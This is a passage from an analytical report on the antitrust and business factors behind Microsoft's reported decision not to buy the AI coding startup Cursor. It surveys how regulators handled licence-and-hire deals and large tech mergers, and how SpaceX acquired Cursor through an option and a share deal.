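| Growth | Flat share of visits | Annualised revenue of $2 billion in February, up from about $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Microsoft's view of it | Few mentions in internal documents | A top priority for Nadella to beat, according to Newcomer's source |
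| Innovation | Features that competitors could readily copy | An agent-based editor and two coding models in six months |
| Corporate customers | A business in its initial stages | Most of the company's revenue, by Sacra's estimate |

Evidence that Microsoft was paying attention to Cursor would probably have been the most damaging, because the CMA had treated Microsoft's lack of interest in Inflection as a sign that the startup put little competitive pressure on it. With Cursor, the CMA would very probably have found a realistic prospect of harm and considered an in-depth investigation, though it wouldn't necessarily have blocked the deal.

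Microsoft could have defended a Cursor deal by citing the CMA's finding that competitors could copy Inflection's features, and arguing that it had similarly matched Cursor's agent mode. Weil thinks the large number of innovative competitors also helped Microsoft in 2024. But the CMA wrote that it can object to the loss of a company's development work without proving that the resulting products would have succeeded. It could therefore still have objected to the deal even if there were doubts about Cursor's ability to keep up with Claude Code.

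### What other authorities decided

The European Commission came close to reviewing the Inflection deal but had to give up. Seven member states had asked it to review the deal, although it was too small for their own merger rules. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that a country can't refer a merger it has no power to review itself. The Commission had until 19 September to decide on the seven requests, according to its statement in IEU Monitoring (2024), but all seven countries withdrew them before then.

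The Commission nevertheless stated that the agreements were a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger. It noted that Inflection would move to a different business afterwards, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). The Dutch authority, ACM, had worried about the effects on innovation and on customers' choice of AI products. It asked for a new power to deal with such cases in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*.

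Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, considered the case next, under its price-based test. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) announced that the hiring and the agreements together amounted to a takeover of Inflection. The deal was worth more than the test's €400 million threshold, but the test also requires substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few users there. Treating the hiring as part of a takeover was a change of policy, because the authority had previously doubted that merger control could apply to hiring a startup's staff, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*.

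The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, later proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a company's potential business in Germany as well as its current operations, according to the law firm Noerr. Cursor would probably have come under German law without either change, since it very likely had far more users there than Pi, although there is no published total.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, was the last to decide. On 13 May 2026, the day Reuters published its story about Cursor, it ordered Microsoft and Inflection to submit their deal for review. The companies' turnover in Brazil was too low to make a filing compulsory, but CADE can also require one in exceptional cases. It reasoned that a young AI company's main assets are often its intellectual property and skilled employees, so the deal was economically similar to an ordinary acquisition. The ruling was unanimous,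 according to CADE's minutes, *Ata da 265ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026), and gave the companies 30 days to comply.

Baumert (2026) reported in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification* that the authority cleared the deal without conditions that July. The clearance came too late to affect Microsoft's thinking about Cursor. But the case showed how long such a deal can stay open to challenge, since Microsoft had to file more than two years after Inflection's staff had moved to the company.

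In the United States, the FTC opened an inquiry in June 2024 into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a review. If Microsoft was required to report the deal, the agency could have sought a fine or suspended the transaction during a full investigation, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*. Microsoft said it was confident it had complied with the law. The FTC has announced no result, and Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (July 2026) reports that no American agency had taken enforcement action over any deal of this type.

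### Windsurf and Groq

By spring 2026 other large companies had made similar arrangements, known as licence-and-hire deals. The one most like a deal for Cursor involved Windsurf, another AI coding assistant startup. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and its research and development team, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Three Democratic senators described the deal in a February 2026 letter to the American antitrust agencies and put its price at $2.4 billion (U.S. Senate, 2026).

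OpenAI had tried to buy Windsurf first, reportedly agreeing in spring 2025 to pay about $3 billion, but the purchase collapsed that July. Press reports named Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology as one obstacle, because OpenAI didn't want Windsurf's technology to reach Microsoft, which owned a competing coding assistant, Copilot. These reports relied on unnamed sources, and other disagreements may have contributed. If the reports were right, Microsoft's ownership of Copilot had already complicated the sale of one coding startup, for reasons unrelated to merger review.

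Google's deal also left the rest of Windsurf available to buy. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, bought it within days, so customers could keep using the product and Google did not own it.

Nvidia made a far larger deal in December 2025. It agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder, its president and other staff. Nvidia already dominated the market for chips used to train models.

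| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What the startup kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Almost all the staff, including two founders | Pi and the underlying technology |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two founders and the research and development team | The coding product, which Cognition then bought |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff | The chip technology |

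Groq's price shows that a company could use this structure for a very large deal, but investors were preparing to value Cursor at two and a half times that price.

### American policy in early 2026

These deals can avoid the usual American merger filing because of how the law defines an acquisition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares, assets or stakes in unincorporated businesses. Job contracts and a non-exclusive licence don't clearly fit any of these categories. Goodwin notes that Nvidia's deal with Groq triggered no merger filing. It also says it is unsettled whether the licence and the hiring together count as a purchase of assets.

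Under a federal regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, officials disregard any transaction or "device" that companies use to avoid a required filing, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The agency must therefore establish why the companies chose a deal's structure, and then decide whether the deal would have needed a filing without it.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in January 2026 that the agency would look at licence-and-hire deals. He partly blamed the previous administration, whose hostility to acquisitions he thought had encouraged companies to find alternatives. But he said the agency had begun to examine whether particular deals had to be reported or were designed to evade the rules. Mark Meador, another FTC commissioner, pointed to research suggesting that companies can use such hiring to neutralise young competitors.

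On 4 February, the senators, Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden, wrote to Ferguson and to Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division until she left office eight days later. They called the deals "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. Their letter cites the anti-avoidance rule and lists earlier inquiries into Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI.

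The senators also described what happened to Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, after Meta bought 49 percent of it and hired its chief executive. Google and other customers left because they saw Scale as part of a competitor, and Scale cut 200 employees. The case shows how licence-and-hire deals can damage the company left behind, although it wasn't a pure example because Meta also bought a large stake.

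None of this had led to a court case by July 2026. Goodwin suggests that the agencies may have found the deals hard to challenge without evidence of deliberate circumvention. An executive considering such a deal for Cursor that spring would have known that the FTC was paying more attention and that no company had yet been punished.

### Could Microsoft have hired Cursor's team instead?

No outlet has reported that Microsoft considered a licence-and-hire deal for Cursor. Microsoft could have tried one, mainly for the speed. It signed a letter of intent with Inflection on 1 March 2024 and the companies announced their deal 18 days later, although Fortune cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had been talking to Suleyman for months. By the time the CMA cleared the deal in September, Inflection's former staff had been working at Microsoft for about half a year. An authority that objects at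 that point has few good options, since it can't order people to return to their old employer.

Moving quickly would have helped Microsoft in April 2026, when SpaceX was about to secure its option on Cursor, but Microsoft might not have been able to move as fast as it had with Inflection. German law forbids companies to complete a merger that meets its thresholds before the competition authority clears it, and the authority had already announced that hiring a startup's team could count as a merger. The CMA doesn't require companies to wait for clearance in most cases, but it could have started a review as soon as it heard of the deal.

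In the United States, the FTC could also have used Microsoft's internal documents as evidence of the company's purpose, if people at Microsoft wrote down the concerns that Reuters reported and the company then hired Cursor's engineers through a licensing deal. Goodwin thinks a challenge would need this kind of evidence. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported in February that the agency was already investigating Microsoft's cloud and AI business, so it might well have looked for such documents.

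Microsoft could reasonably have answered that when a company drops a purchase because it would remove a competitor, a smaller deal that leaves the competitor in business may solve the problem that worried the regulators. Windsurf's product survived this way under Cognition. The argument would have depended on whether Cursor could still compete after losing its founders and best engineers. If its customers had left, as Scale's did, the deal would have affected competition much as a merger would.

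The price would have been another difficulty. Inflection had little prospect of paying for its own research, so its investors had good reason to accept a fraction of its last valuation. Cursor's investors were expecting about $50 billion and had other options. They would have kept their shares, but the company would have been worth much less without its developers, and Microsoft would have had to make up the difference. Microsoft would have struggled to explain a payment of tens of billions of dollars, for a licence that other companies could also buy, as anything but a purchase of the company. Truell would also have had to leave the company he had refused to sell to OpenAI.

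For that money, Microsoft would have received the staff, who could have applied their methods to Copilot. But the subscriptions, corporate contracts and user feedback would have stayed with Cursor, so Microsoft had to buy the company if it wanted the developers who had chosen Cursor over Copilot.

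## Was the fear of regulators reason enough to walk away?

The fear of regulators was probably reason enough to walk away, though more because of the likely delay than the chance of losing. Authorities had approved several large technology mergers by spring 2026, and Microsoft would have had a serious defence in court. But a review could easily have lasted more than a year, and Cursor's business was changing within months. Microsoft had spent 21 months getting approval to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard, at a higher price than investors were putting on Cursor. Since it was willing to endure a long review for a company it wanted enough, the reported fear best explains the decision if Microsoft was also lukewarm about Cursor for other reasons.

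### The investigations Microsoft already faced

The FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reports that the investigation covers cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI. The agency is examining how Microsoft runs businesses it already owns, so the investigation could not itself have stopped a purchase.

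Most of the FTC's questions concern licensing. Customers complain that since Microsoft changed its terms in 2019, running its software on another company's cloud has cost much more than running it on Azure. The FTC is also asking how Microsoft bundles AI and security software with Windows and Office, according to Bloomberg Government. About a third of the questions it sent Microsoft in 2024 dealt with AI and reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own work after investing in OpenAI. If Microsoft had tried to buy Cursor, officials with that concern would surely have asked whether it meant to keep developing two coding agents. The Information adds that the agency asked rivals how Microsoft sells its Copilot software. That appears to mean the assistant in Office, and the reports don't mention GitHub Copilot.

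The investigation continued after the change of government. Before becoming FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson promised in a post quoted by ProPublica to end "Big Tech's vendetta against competition and free speech". In early 2026, shortly before Microsoft considered buying Cursor, the FTC sent legal demands for information to at least six of Microsoft's competitors.

William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, told Feiner for *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* that such demands usually come in the earlier stages of a case. If the staff recommend a lawsuit, the agency's two commissioners, both Republicans, will vote on it. The agency could also drop the matter quietly. It does not appear to have done either yet, and Microsoft says it is cooperating fully.

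The board of Britain's CMA decided on 25 March 2026 to investigate Microsoft's business software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority announced strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026). The CMA published its plans on 31 March, so Microsoft knew about the case while it was probably considering Cursor. The investigation formally began on 14 May, the day after Reuters' story.

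The CMA is deciding whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", which a 2024 law defines as substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a digital activity. The CMA can set rules for the conduct of a company with this status without first proving that it broke the law. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) covers Windows, Windows Server, databases, security software, and the Office suite and its AI features. It doesn't mention GitHub or VS Code.

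In October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft this status. It also plans to examine whether other AI suppliers can compete on equal terms with Microsoft's Copilot (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). Microsoft objected that the scope was too broad and that commercial success doesn't prove entrenched market power, while Google supported the proposal (EconoTimes, 2026, *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision*). The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to decide.

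A company with strategic market status has to tell the CMA about most purchases worth £25 million or more before completing them, if the target has a connection to the UK. Microsoft had no such duty in spring 2026, but it had a similar one in the European Union, which had named it a "gatekeeper" in 2023 because of Windows. Gatekeepers must inform the European Commission of every planned purchase in the digital sector, even one too small to need approval. The Commission would therefore have learned about a Cursor deal early, whatever Cursor's European sales. The EU may soon make Microsoft's cloud a gatekeeper service too, according to *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (Hale, 2026).

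All this had little bearing on whether the merger was lawful. A judge would have looked at competition between coding tools, which has nothing to do with the price of running Windows on Amazon's cloud. But it would have made a review of the Cursor purchase more burdensome. The FTC had staff who knew Microsoft well and was already in touch with competitors who had complaints. Microsoft would also have had to hand over internal documents about its AI strategy to an agency that was looking for such material in another case. A cautious lawyer might have advised against the purchase for that reason alone.

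### How authorities were treating large technology mergers

Recent merger decisions could have given Microsoft reason for either optimism or pessimism. The three mergers below all closed between July 2025 and March 2026.

| Deal | Price | Did the buyer compete with the target? | Outcome | Time from announcement to closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Wiz | $32 billion | Only slightly | Approved without conditions | 12 months |
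| Synopsys and Ansys | $35 billion | In a few products | Approved after the sale of those products | 18 months |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper | $14 billion | Yes | Lawsuit, then a settlement | 18 months |

Google's purchase of Wiz, which makes security software for cloud computing, was the most encouraging precedent for Microsoft. American judges had ruled that Google illegally monopolised internet search and parts of online advertising, yet the Justice Department allowed the deal, the largest acquisition in Google's history. The European Commission approved it in February 2026, reasoning that Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and that customers could switch to other security suppliers. Evidently, a company under investigation for its conduct could still buy a large startup. But Google had no product that competed with Wiz as directly as Copilot competed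 with Cursor.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper is a closer parallel. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for companies, behind Cisco. The Justice Department sued to stop the merger in January 2025, days after President Trump took office. It settled in June, shortly before the trial, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreeing to sell a small product line and license some of Juniper's software. The department dismissed two senior antitrust officials after a dispute over the settlement.

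Microsoft could have concluded that the government would sue over a clear overlap but might later settle on easy terms. The FTC had also become more willing to settle, as it did with Synopsys and Ansys, which make software for designing chips and other products. But those companies could sell the few products that overlapped and keep the rest, and Microsoft could not have done the same.

The courts were just as hard to predict. In November 2025 a judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly through its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, mainly because TikTok and YouTube had changed the market. Microsoft could have argued that Claude Code had changed the market for coding tools in the same way. In January 2026, however, another judge stopped the heart-valve maker Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve. Edwards already owned the only other company testing a similar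 device in American patients, and the FTC argued that the merger would end competition between the two. The FTC could have argued the same about Copilot and Cursor, though they had far more competitors.

The mood in Britain was friendlier to business than it had been a few years earlier. The government had told the CMA to pay more attention to economic growth, and Slaughter and May says this was one influence on the CMA's decisions about cloud computing. The CMA had also accepted voluntary changes from Microsoft and Amazon to address some of its concerns about the cloud.

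Two later changes have made American review less burdensome for companies, or at least easier to influence. The Supreme Court weakened the FTC's independence and left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the FTC has also decided to challenge mergers only in federal court. Previously, it could continue a case before its own administrative judge even after a federal court had refused to stop the merger, a procedure Microsoft knew well.

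### The Activision review

Microsoft announced on 18 January 2022 that it would buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of Call of Duty, for $69 billion. It expected to complete the purchase by mid-2023. The FTC sued in December 2022, arguing that Microsoft, which makes the Xbox, could withhold Activision's games from competing consoles and streaming services or offer them on worse terms.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, blocked Microsoft's purchase of Activision in April 2023. It accepted that Microsoft would keep selling Call of Duty for Sony's PlayStation, but feared the deal would harm competition in cloud gaming, where players stream games over the internet from a data centre. The European Commission examined the same market and approved the deal less than three weeks later, after Microsoft promised that European customers could stream Activision's games on any cloud service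 for ten years. Microsoft also signed ten-year contracts to supply Call of Duty to Nintendo and, in July 2023, to Sony.

In July 2023 a federal judge in California refused the FTC's request to halt Microsoft's purchase of Activision. The merger agreement was due to expire a week later, and the British ban was still in force. The companies extended the agreement by three months, and Microsoft raised the fee it would owe if the deal failed from $3 billion to as much as $4.5 billion. To satisfy the CMA, the British regulator, Microsoft then sold the French publisher Ubisoft 15 years of cloud streaming rights to Activision's games outside Europe. The CMA approved the revised deal on 13 October, and the purchase closed that day.

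The FTC continued its case even then. When Microsoft announced 1,900 job cuts in its games business in early 2024, the agency told an appeals court that the cuts contradicted Microsoft's earlier statements about how it would run Activision, as Techdirt's *FTC* (2024) describes. The FTC lost the appeal in May 2025 and dropped the case later that month, more than three years after Microsoft announced the deal.

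Microsoft was eventually able to buy Activision, which might have encouraged it to bid for Cursor. But the authorities had mainly worried that Microsoft would keep Activision's games from its rivals, and Microsoft could address that with contracts and licences. A promise to supply competitors would not have restored the competition between Copilot and Cursor. Activision was also better able than Cursor to wait out a review. It released a new Call of Duty during its own and sold $1 billion worth in ten days.

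### What a long wait would have cost

Until a merger closes, the two companies have to behave as competitors. Microsoft could have sold Cursor computing power on ordinary commercial terms, but it could not have merged the research teams, directed Cursor's product or combined the two companies' customer data. The company being bought also usually promises to run its business as before and to ask the buyer before raising money or making large acquisitions. Cursor was about to raise money to train larger models, and a merger agreement would probably have put that on hold and left Cursor dependent on whatever Microsoft agreed to provide.

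A fixed price is a problem when a company grows this fast. Cursor forecast that its annualised revenue would triple in ten months. At that pace, revenue grows by a factor of 3^(*t*/10) in *t* months, doubling about every six months. The table applies this growth rate to the waits in earlier cases.

| Wait | Earlier case of that length | Cursor's annualised revenue afterwards | $50 billion as a multiple of it |
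|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $2 billion | 25 |
| 12 months | Google and Wiz | $7.5 billion | 7 |
| 18 months | Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper | $14 billion | 3.5 |
| 21 months | Microsoft and Activision | $20 billion | 2.5 |

Growth would almost certainly have slowed before the last row. But a Cursor shareholder who believed even half of the forecast would not have wanted to fix the price at $50 billion and wait a year and a half for the money. Microsoft had the opposite worry. The share of developers using Cursor at work fell by a third between JetBrains' two surveys, which were about five months apart. If that decline had continued, Microsoft would have had to pay $50 billion for a product that was losing users.

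Delay can ruin a deal that would be worth attempting despite a fairly high risk of prohibition, as some invented figures show. Suppose Cursor is worth $60 billion to Microsoft when they sign, the price is $50 billion, and the authorities are only 60 percent likely to approve. If they don't, Microsoft owes Cursor $3 billion. As long as Cursor keeps its value, the attempt still makes sense, because the average gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3, or $4.8 billion. Now suppose that approval is certain but Cursor loses a fifth of its value during the review. Microsoft then pays $50 billion for a company worth $48 billion to it.

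Cursor's value depended heavily on its staff, and they could leave. Reuters reported that AI researchers could easily command tens of millions of dollars or more, and California, where Cursor is based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft could have offered bonuses to those who stayed until closing, but the bonuses would have had to be very large, and the people who stayed only for the money might not have been the ones who could build the next Composer.

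Cursor's suppliers could have reacted too. In June 2025, amid press reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models at short notice, although the purchase hadn't closed. Anthropic might have been more lenient with a Microsoft-owned Cursor, since Microsoft was a large customer, but Cursor's users would have spent months unsure whether they would keep access to Claude.

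Some startups survive a long wait. Adobe agreed to buy Figma, a fast-growing maker of design software, for $20 billion in September 2022. The two companies had competing products, and Adobe gave up after 15 months when the CMA and the European Commission objected. It paid Figma $1 billion, and Figma kept growing and listed on the stock market in 2025. Amazon spent about 18 months trying to buy iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. When the deal collapsed in January 2024, iRobot cut nearly a third of its staff, and it went bankrupt less than two years later. Cursor was growing fast, like Figma, but it had much thinner margins and stronger new competitors.

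### Other explanations

Reuters' sources described Microsoft as the one that backed away. Cursor may instead have wanted to stay independent, since it had turned OpenAI down and Truell was known for holding out. But if Cursor refused, the sources were wrong or left out the most important part. Truell also accepted SpaceX's terms in April, which shows that he would sell under some conditions. A possible explanation that fits Reuters' account better is that people at Microsoft expected Truell to demand a great deal of money and certainty, which a buyer facing a long review could not easily offer.

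The price is a more plausible reason. At $50 billion, Microsoft would have paid about 25 times annualised revenue for a company that made little or no gross profit. It had paid about eight times annual sales for Activision, which had earned $2.7 billion the year before the deal. Microsoft then turned to Inception, which was far cheaper but also had no large product competing with Microsoft's, so either price or fear of regulators could explain that choice. No source has said that Microsoft found Cursor's price too high.

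The regulatory explanation is compatible with Reuters' account, because a buyer should pay less for a company it may never be allowed to own. The price could have been acceptable if Microsoft had expected quick approval, but too high once its lawyers estimated the wait. People involved could then truthfully say that regulators were the reason, while a colleague who worked on the valuation could blame the price.

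Data-centre spending is a weaker explanation. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion on data centres and other capital investment in the last three months of 2025. When it reported this in January, it lost $357 billion in market value in a day. A Michigan pension fund later sued, accusing Microsoft of hiding rising AI costs and a slowdown at Azure, according to *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026). The lawsuit came too late to affect the decision about Cursor, but the fall in the share price came early enough that it could have. Executives would have known that investors would not welcome another $50 billion of AI spending.

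Still, Microsoft could have afforded Cursor. The price equaled about four months of capital spending at that rate, and Microsoft could have paid in shares, as SpaceX later did. For a company worth about $3 trillion, that would have meant issuing less than 2 percent more stock. Reuters' account doesn't rule out a concern about spending, but nobody has reported one, and Microsoft was looking for other AI companies to buy at the same time.

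Cursor's overlap with Copilot is the most convincing of these explanations and the easiest to reconcile with Reuters' reporting. The more alike the two products were, the less Microsoft gained from owning both and the more likely a regulator was to object. An executive who said "we already have Copilot" could have meant either problem. If Cursor had offered something Microsoft badly lacked, Microsoft might have accepted the risk of a long review, as it did for Activision.

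Microsoft already owned Copilot when it first looked at Cursor, so owning Copilot can't by itself explain why Microsoft became interested and then stopped. Something must have changed in those few weeks. Legal advice is a plausible cause, because a company usually decides that a target is attractive before it pays lawyers to estimate how long approval would take. A first serious discussion of the price or news of SpaceX's interest could have had the same effect.

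## How was SpaceX able to buy Cursor?

SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in stock and closed the deal 59 days after announcing that it would go ahead. It could move that quickly mainly because it had very little coding business of its own, so the purchase removed little competition. It also had the computing power Cursor needed to train larger models, and could start supplying it under a separate contract before the purchase closed. Microsoft could have matched the price and perhaps the computing power, but Cursor would still have overlapped with Copilot.

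### The option and the $10 billion

SpaceX merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. In April it signed two contracts with Cursor. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an updated draft of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes both. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX would give Cursor access to clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The two companies would also improve existing models together, including Grok, and might develop new ones. The option agreement gave SpaceX the right, but not the obligation, to buy Cursor at a set price.

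In the United States, an option like this generally needs no merger filing until the holder wants to use it. SpaceX could therefore shut out other buyers in April without waiting for regulators. Microsoft could also have asked for an option, but Cursor would have had less reason to grant one to a company that might never get approval to use it.

SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion if it did not buy the company. According to the prospectus, $1.5 billion of this was a termination fee under the option agreement, and the other $8.5 billion was a "deferred services fee" under the compute agreement. Both fell due if SpaceX ended the option, or if Cursor ended it because SpaceX had seriously broken its terms. Press reports described the $10 billion in different ways. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX's announcement presented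 it as payment for the companies' work together. A month later, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) called it a breakup fee.

Most of the $10 billion was nominally for services, but all of it worked like a breakup fee because Cursor would get it only if the deal fell through. Business Insider wrongly described the larger part as computing power. SpaceX had to pay both fees in cash, or in shares if it had not yet listed.

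The fee was unusually large, at a sixth of the purchase price, whereas the most Microsoft ever promised Activision was about 6.5 percent. *SpaceX's IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year. A failed deal would therefore have left Cursor with several times as much money as before, which made it much safer to stop raising money from other investors and wait for SpaceX.

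Such a promise would have cost Microsoft more. In the earlier invented example, Microsoft had a 60 percent chance of gaining $10 billion from the purchase. Raising the fee for failure from $3 billion to $10 billion cuts its average gain from $4.8 billion to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or $2 billion. With the same fee, a buyer with a 95 percent chance of approval would still gain $9 billion on average.

### Why SpaceX waited for its listing

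*A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026) reports that SpaceX planned to sell 555.6 million shares at $135 each, raising about $75 billion. SpaceX began trading on 12 June. It then had 30 days to decide whether to buy Cursor but took only two trading days, according to *SpaceX Pounces on $60 Billion Cursor Takeover Days After IPO* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the law firm that advised Cursor, describes the 16 June announcement as the exercise of a call option, a right to buy at an agreed price.

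SpaceX may have waited until after its listing because it was paying for Cursor in shares. Before the listing, those shares had no market price, so the two companies would have had to agree on SpaceX's value as well as Cursor's. Afterwards, they could use the market price. The contract valued Cursor at $60 billion, and the number of shares SpaceX would issue was that amount divided by its average share price over the seven trading days before closing, weighted by trading volume. SpaceX would issue about 444 million shares at an average price of $135, or 400 million at $150. If the price fell before closing, SpaceX would have to issue more shares, leaving its existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

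Paying in shares also let SpaceX keep the money from its listing for rockets and data centres. Its revenue in 2025 was only about $18.7 billion, so a cash purchase would have used most of what it raised. Tully estimated that buying Cursor would dilute SpaceX's shareholders by about 3.5 percent.

On 14 August SpaceX issued 389,289,254 shares in exchange for Cursor's outstanding stock. At that day's price of $136.20, they were worth about $53 billion. SpaceX also converted Cursor employees' vested stock units into shares and took over their options and unvested awards, which presumably account for the rest of the $60 billion.

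### What each company wanted

Cursor mainly wanted computing power, and it could hardly have bought enough on its own. In May, another SpaceX customer, Anthropic, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs and related equipment. At that rate, all of Cursor's cash would have paid for the same capacity for a little over two months.

When the purchase closed, Cursor wrote that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. It expected to build stronger models that cost less to run. Such models would help with both problems that Claude Code had caused Cursor, which paid a margin to a competing supplier and lacked a leading model of its own. But using SpaceX's chips still has a cost, because SpaceX can't rent out the GPUs that serve Cursor's customers.

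SpaceX wanted a coding product that businesses already used. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes how xAI had sold little to businesses and had been through job cuts and restructurings. SpaceX also openly wanted Cursor's data, telling investors that it expected developers' prompts, repeated attempts and design decisions to improve Grok. One can only infer that Microsoft had the same motive. Coding data is especially useful for training because a computer can check much of it, for instance by running the code.

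### How much the two companies competed

An authority looking at SpaceX and Cursor would have seen a very different combination from Microsoft and Cursor.

| | Microsoft | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Its own coding assistant | GitHub Copilot, which 29% of developers used at work in January | Grok coding tools, with limited business adoption |
| Its interest in another leading coding tool | About 27% of OpenAI, which makes Codex | None reported |
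| What it controlled that other coding companies used | VS Code, GitHub and the Azure cloud | Data centres, with Anthropic as a customer |

The fullest published argument about the deal's effect on competition is IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack*, an opinion article that appeared before SpaceX used its option. It argues that the purchase was mainly vertical, joining companies at different stages of production. SpaceX had chips and foundation models, while Cursor had a popular product and needed both. The article acknowledges some horizontal overlap, because xAI had released a competing coding product, grok-code-fast-1, and Composer overlapped with Grok. It argues that this overlap was too small to justify the stricter scrutiny applied to mergers between competitors.

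The evidence supports the argument that SpaceX and Cursor overlapped little. If Cursor had 20 percent of the market, the rise in the HHI would pass the American threshold of 100 only if SpaceX had more than 2.5 percent. None of the Grok tools ranked among the four leaders in JetBrains' surveys. A competition authority could still have argued that SpaceX, which had its own models and enormous data centres, would have become a serious competitor without buying Cursor. xAI's poor record with business customers made that hard to prove, and several other companies had the money and models to try to become serious competitors too.

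The vertical side of the deal deserves more attention than the article gives it, because SpaceX supplied computing to Anthropic, whose Claude Code was Cursor's strongest competitor. After the first three months, either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could have tried to help Cursor by cutting off Anthropic.

SpaceX would have had little reason to cut off Anthropic's computing power to help Cursor. Anthropic was paying SpaceX about five times as much each month as Cursor was earning from all its customers in the spring. SpaceX could have recovered some of that money by renting the chips to someone else or using them itself, but Cursor would still have needed to win a great many of Claude Code's users to make the move worthwhile. Anthropic could also rent computing power from other companies. SpaceX signed the contract in May, when it already had an option to buy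 Cursor, which suggests that it considered the two businesses compatible.

IPWatchdog contrasts the deal with Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors licensed. Nvidia gave up in early 2022 after the FTC sued to stop it. Those competitors could not easily replace Arm's designs, whereas developers had plenty of alternatives to Cursor and model makers had other sources of chips.

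Cursor also gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a way to reach developers, and this is the weakest point in the case that the vertical merger was harmless. SpaceX could now favour Grok in Cursor, and it told investors that working with Cursor could expand the distribution of its own models. The three large laboratories could manage this because they had their own coding tools, but a smaller model maker without one would have had more to lose. Even so, an authority would have struggled to show that developers would suffer, since they could switch to another editor if Cursor hid the model they wanted.

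### Keeping the companies apart

In the second half of May, xAI's general counsel, James Burnham, told staff to limit their contact with Cursor's employees to what the technical partnership required, according to people familiar with the guidelines cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026). He probably did so to avoid breaking merger law, which the partnership made unusually easy to do.

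Until the American waiting period ends, the buyer may not take control of the target's business. Lawyers call a breach of this rule "gun-jumping". In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over decisions about the target's drilling too early. Even after the waiting period, a separate law against agreements between competitors can forbid the companies to coordinate prices or share sensitive plans until the merger closes.

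SpaceX and Cursor had a legitimate reason to talk, because their engineers were training models together. An xAI engineer could discuss a training run with a colleague at Cursor, but discussing Cursor's prices, largest customers or next product could have caused trouble. SpaceX had not yet exercised its option, and if it had decided not to buy Cursor, the two companies would have gone back to competing, each keeping whatever it had learned about the other.

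SpaceX and Cursor accomplished a lot together while they were still separate companies. They released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, according to The Next Web. Grok 4.6 followed two days before the purchase closed, and Cursor called it an early example of what they could build together. Cursor also kept making its own deals, announcing on 13 August that another startup, Firetiger, was joining it. A long review would have hurt Cursor less than it hurts most targets, because the compute agreement gave it much of what it wanted from the merger. Microsoft could have offered a similar contract, though its lawyers would have had to police contact between two teams that competed much more closely.

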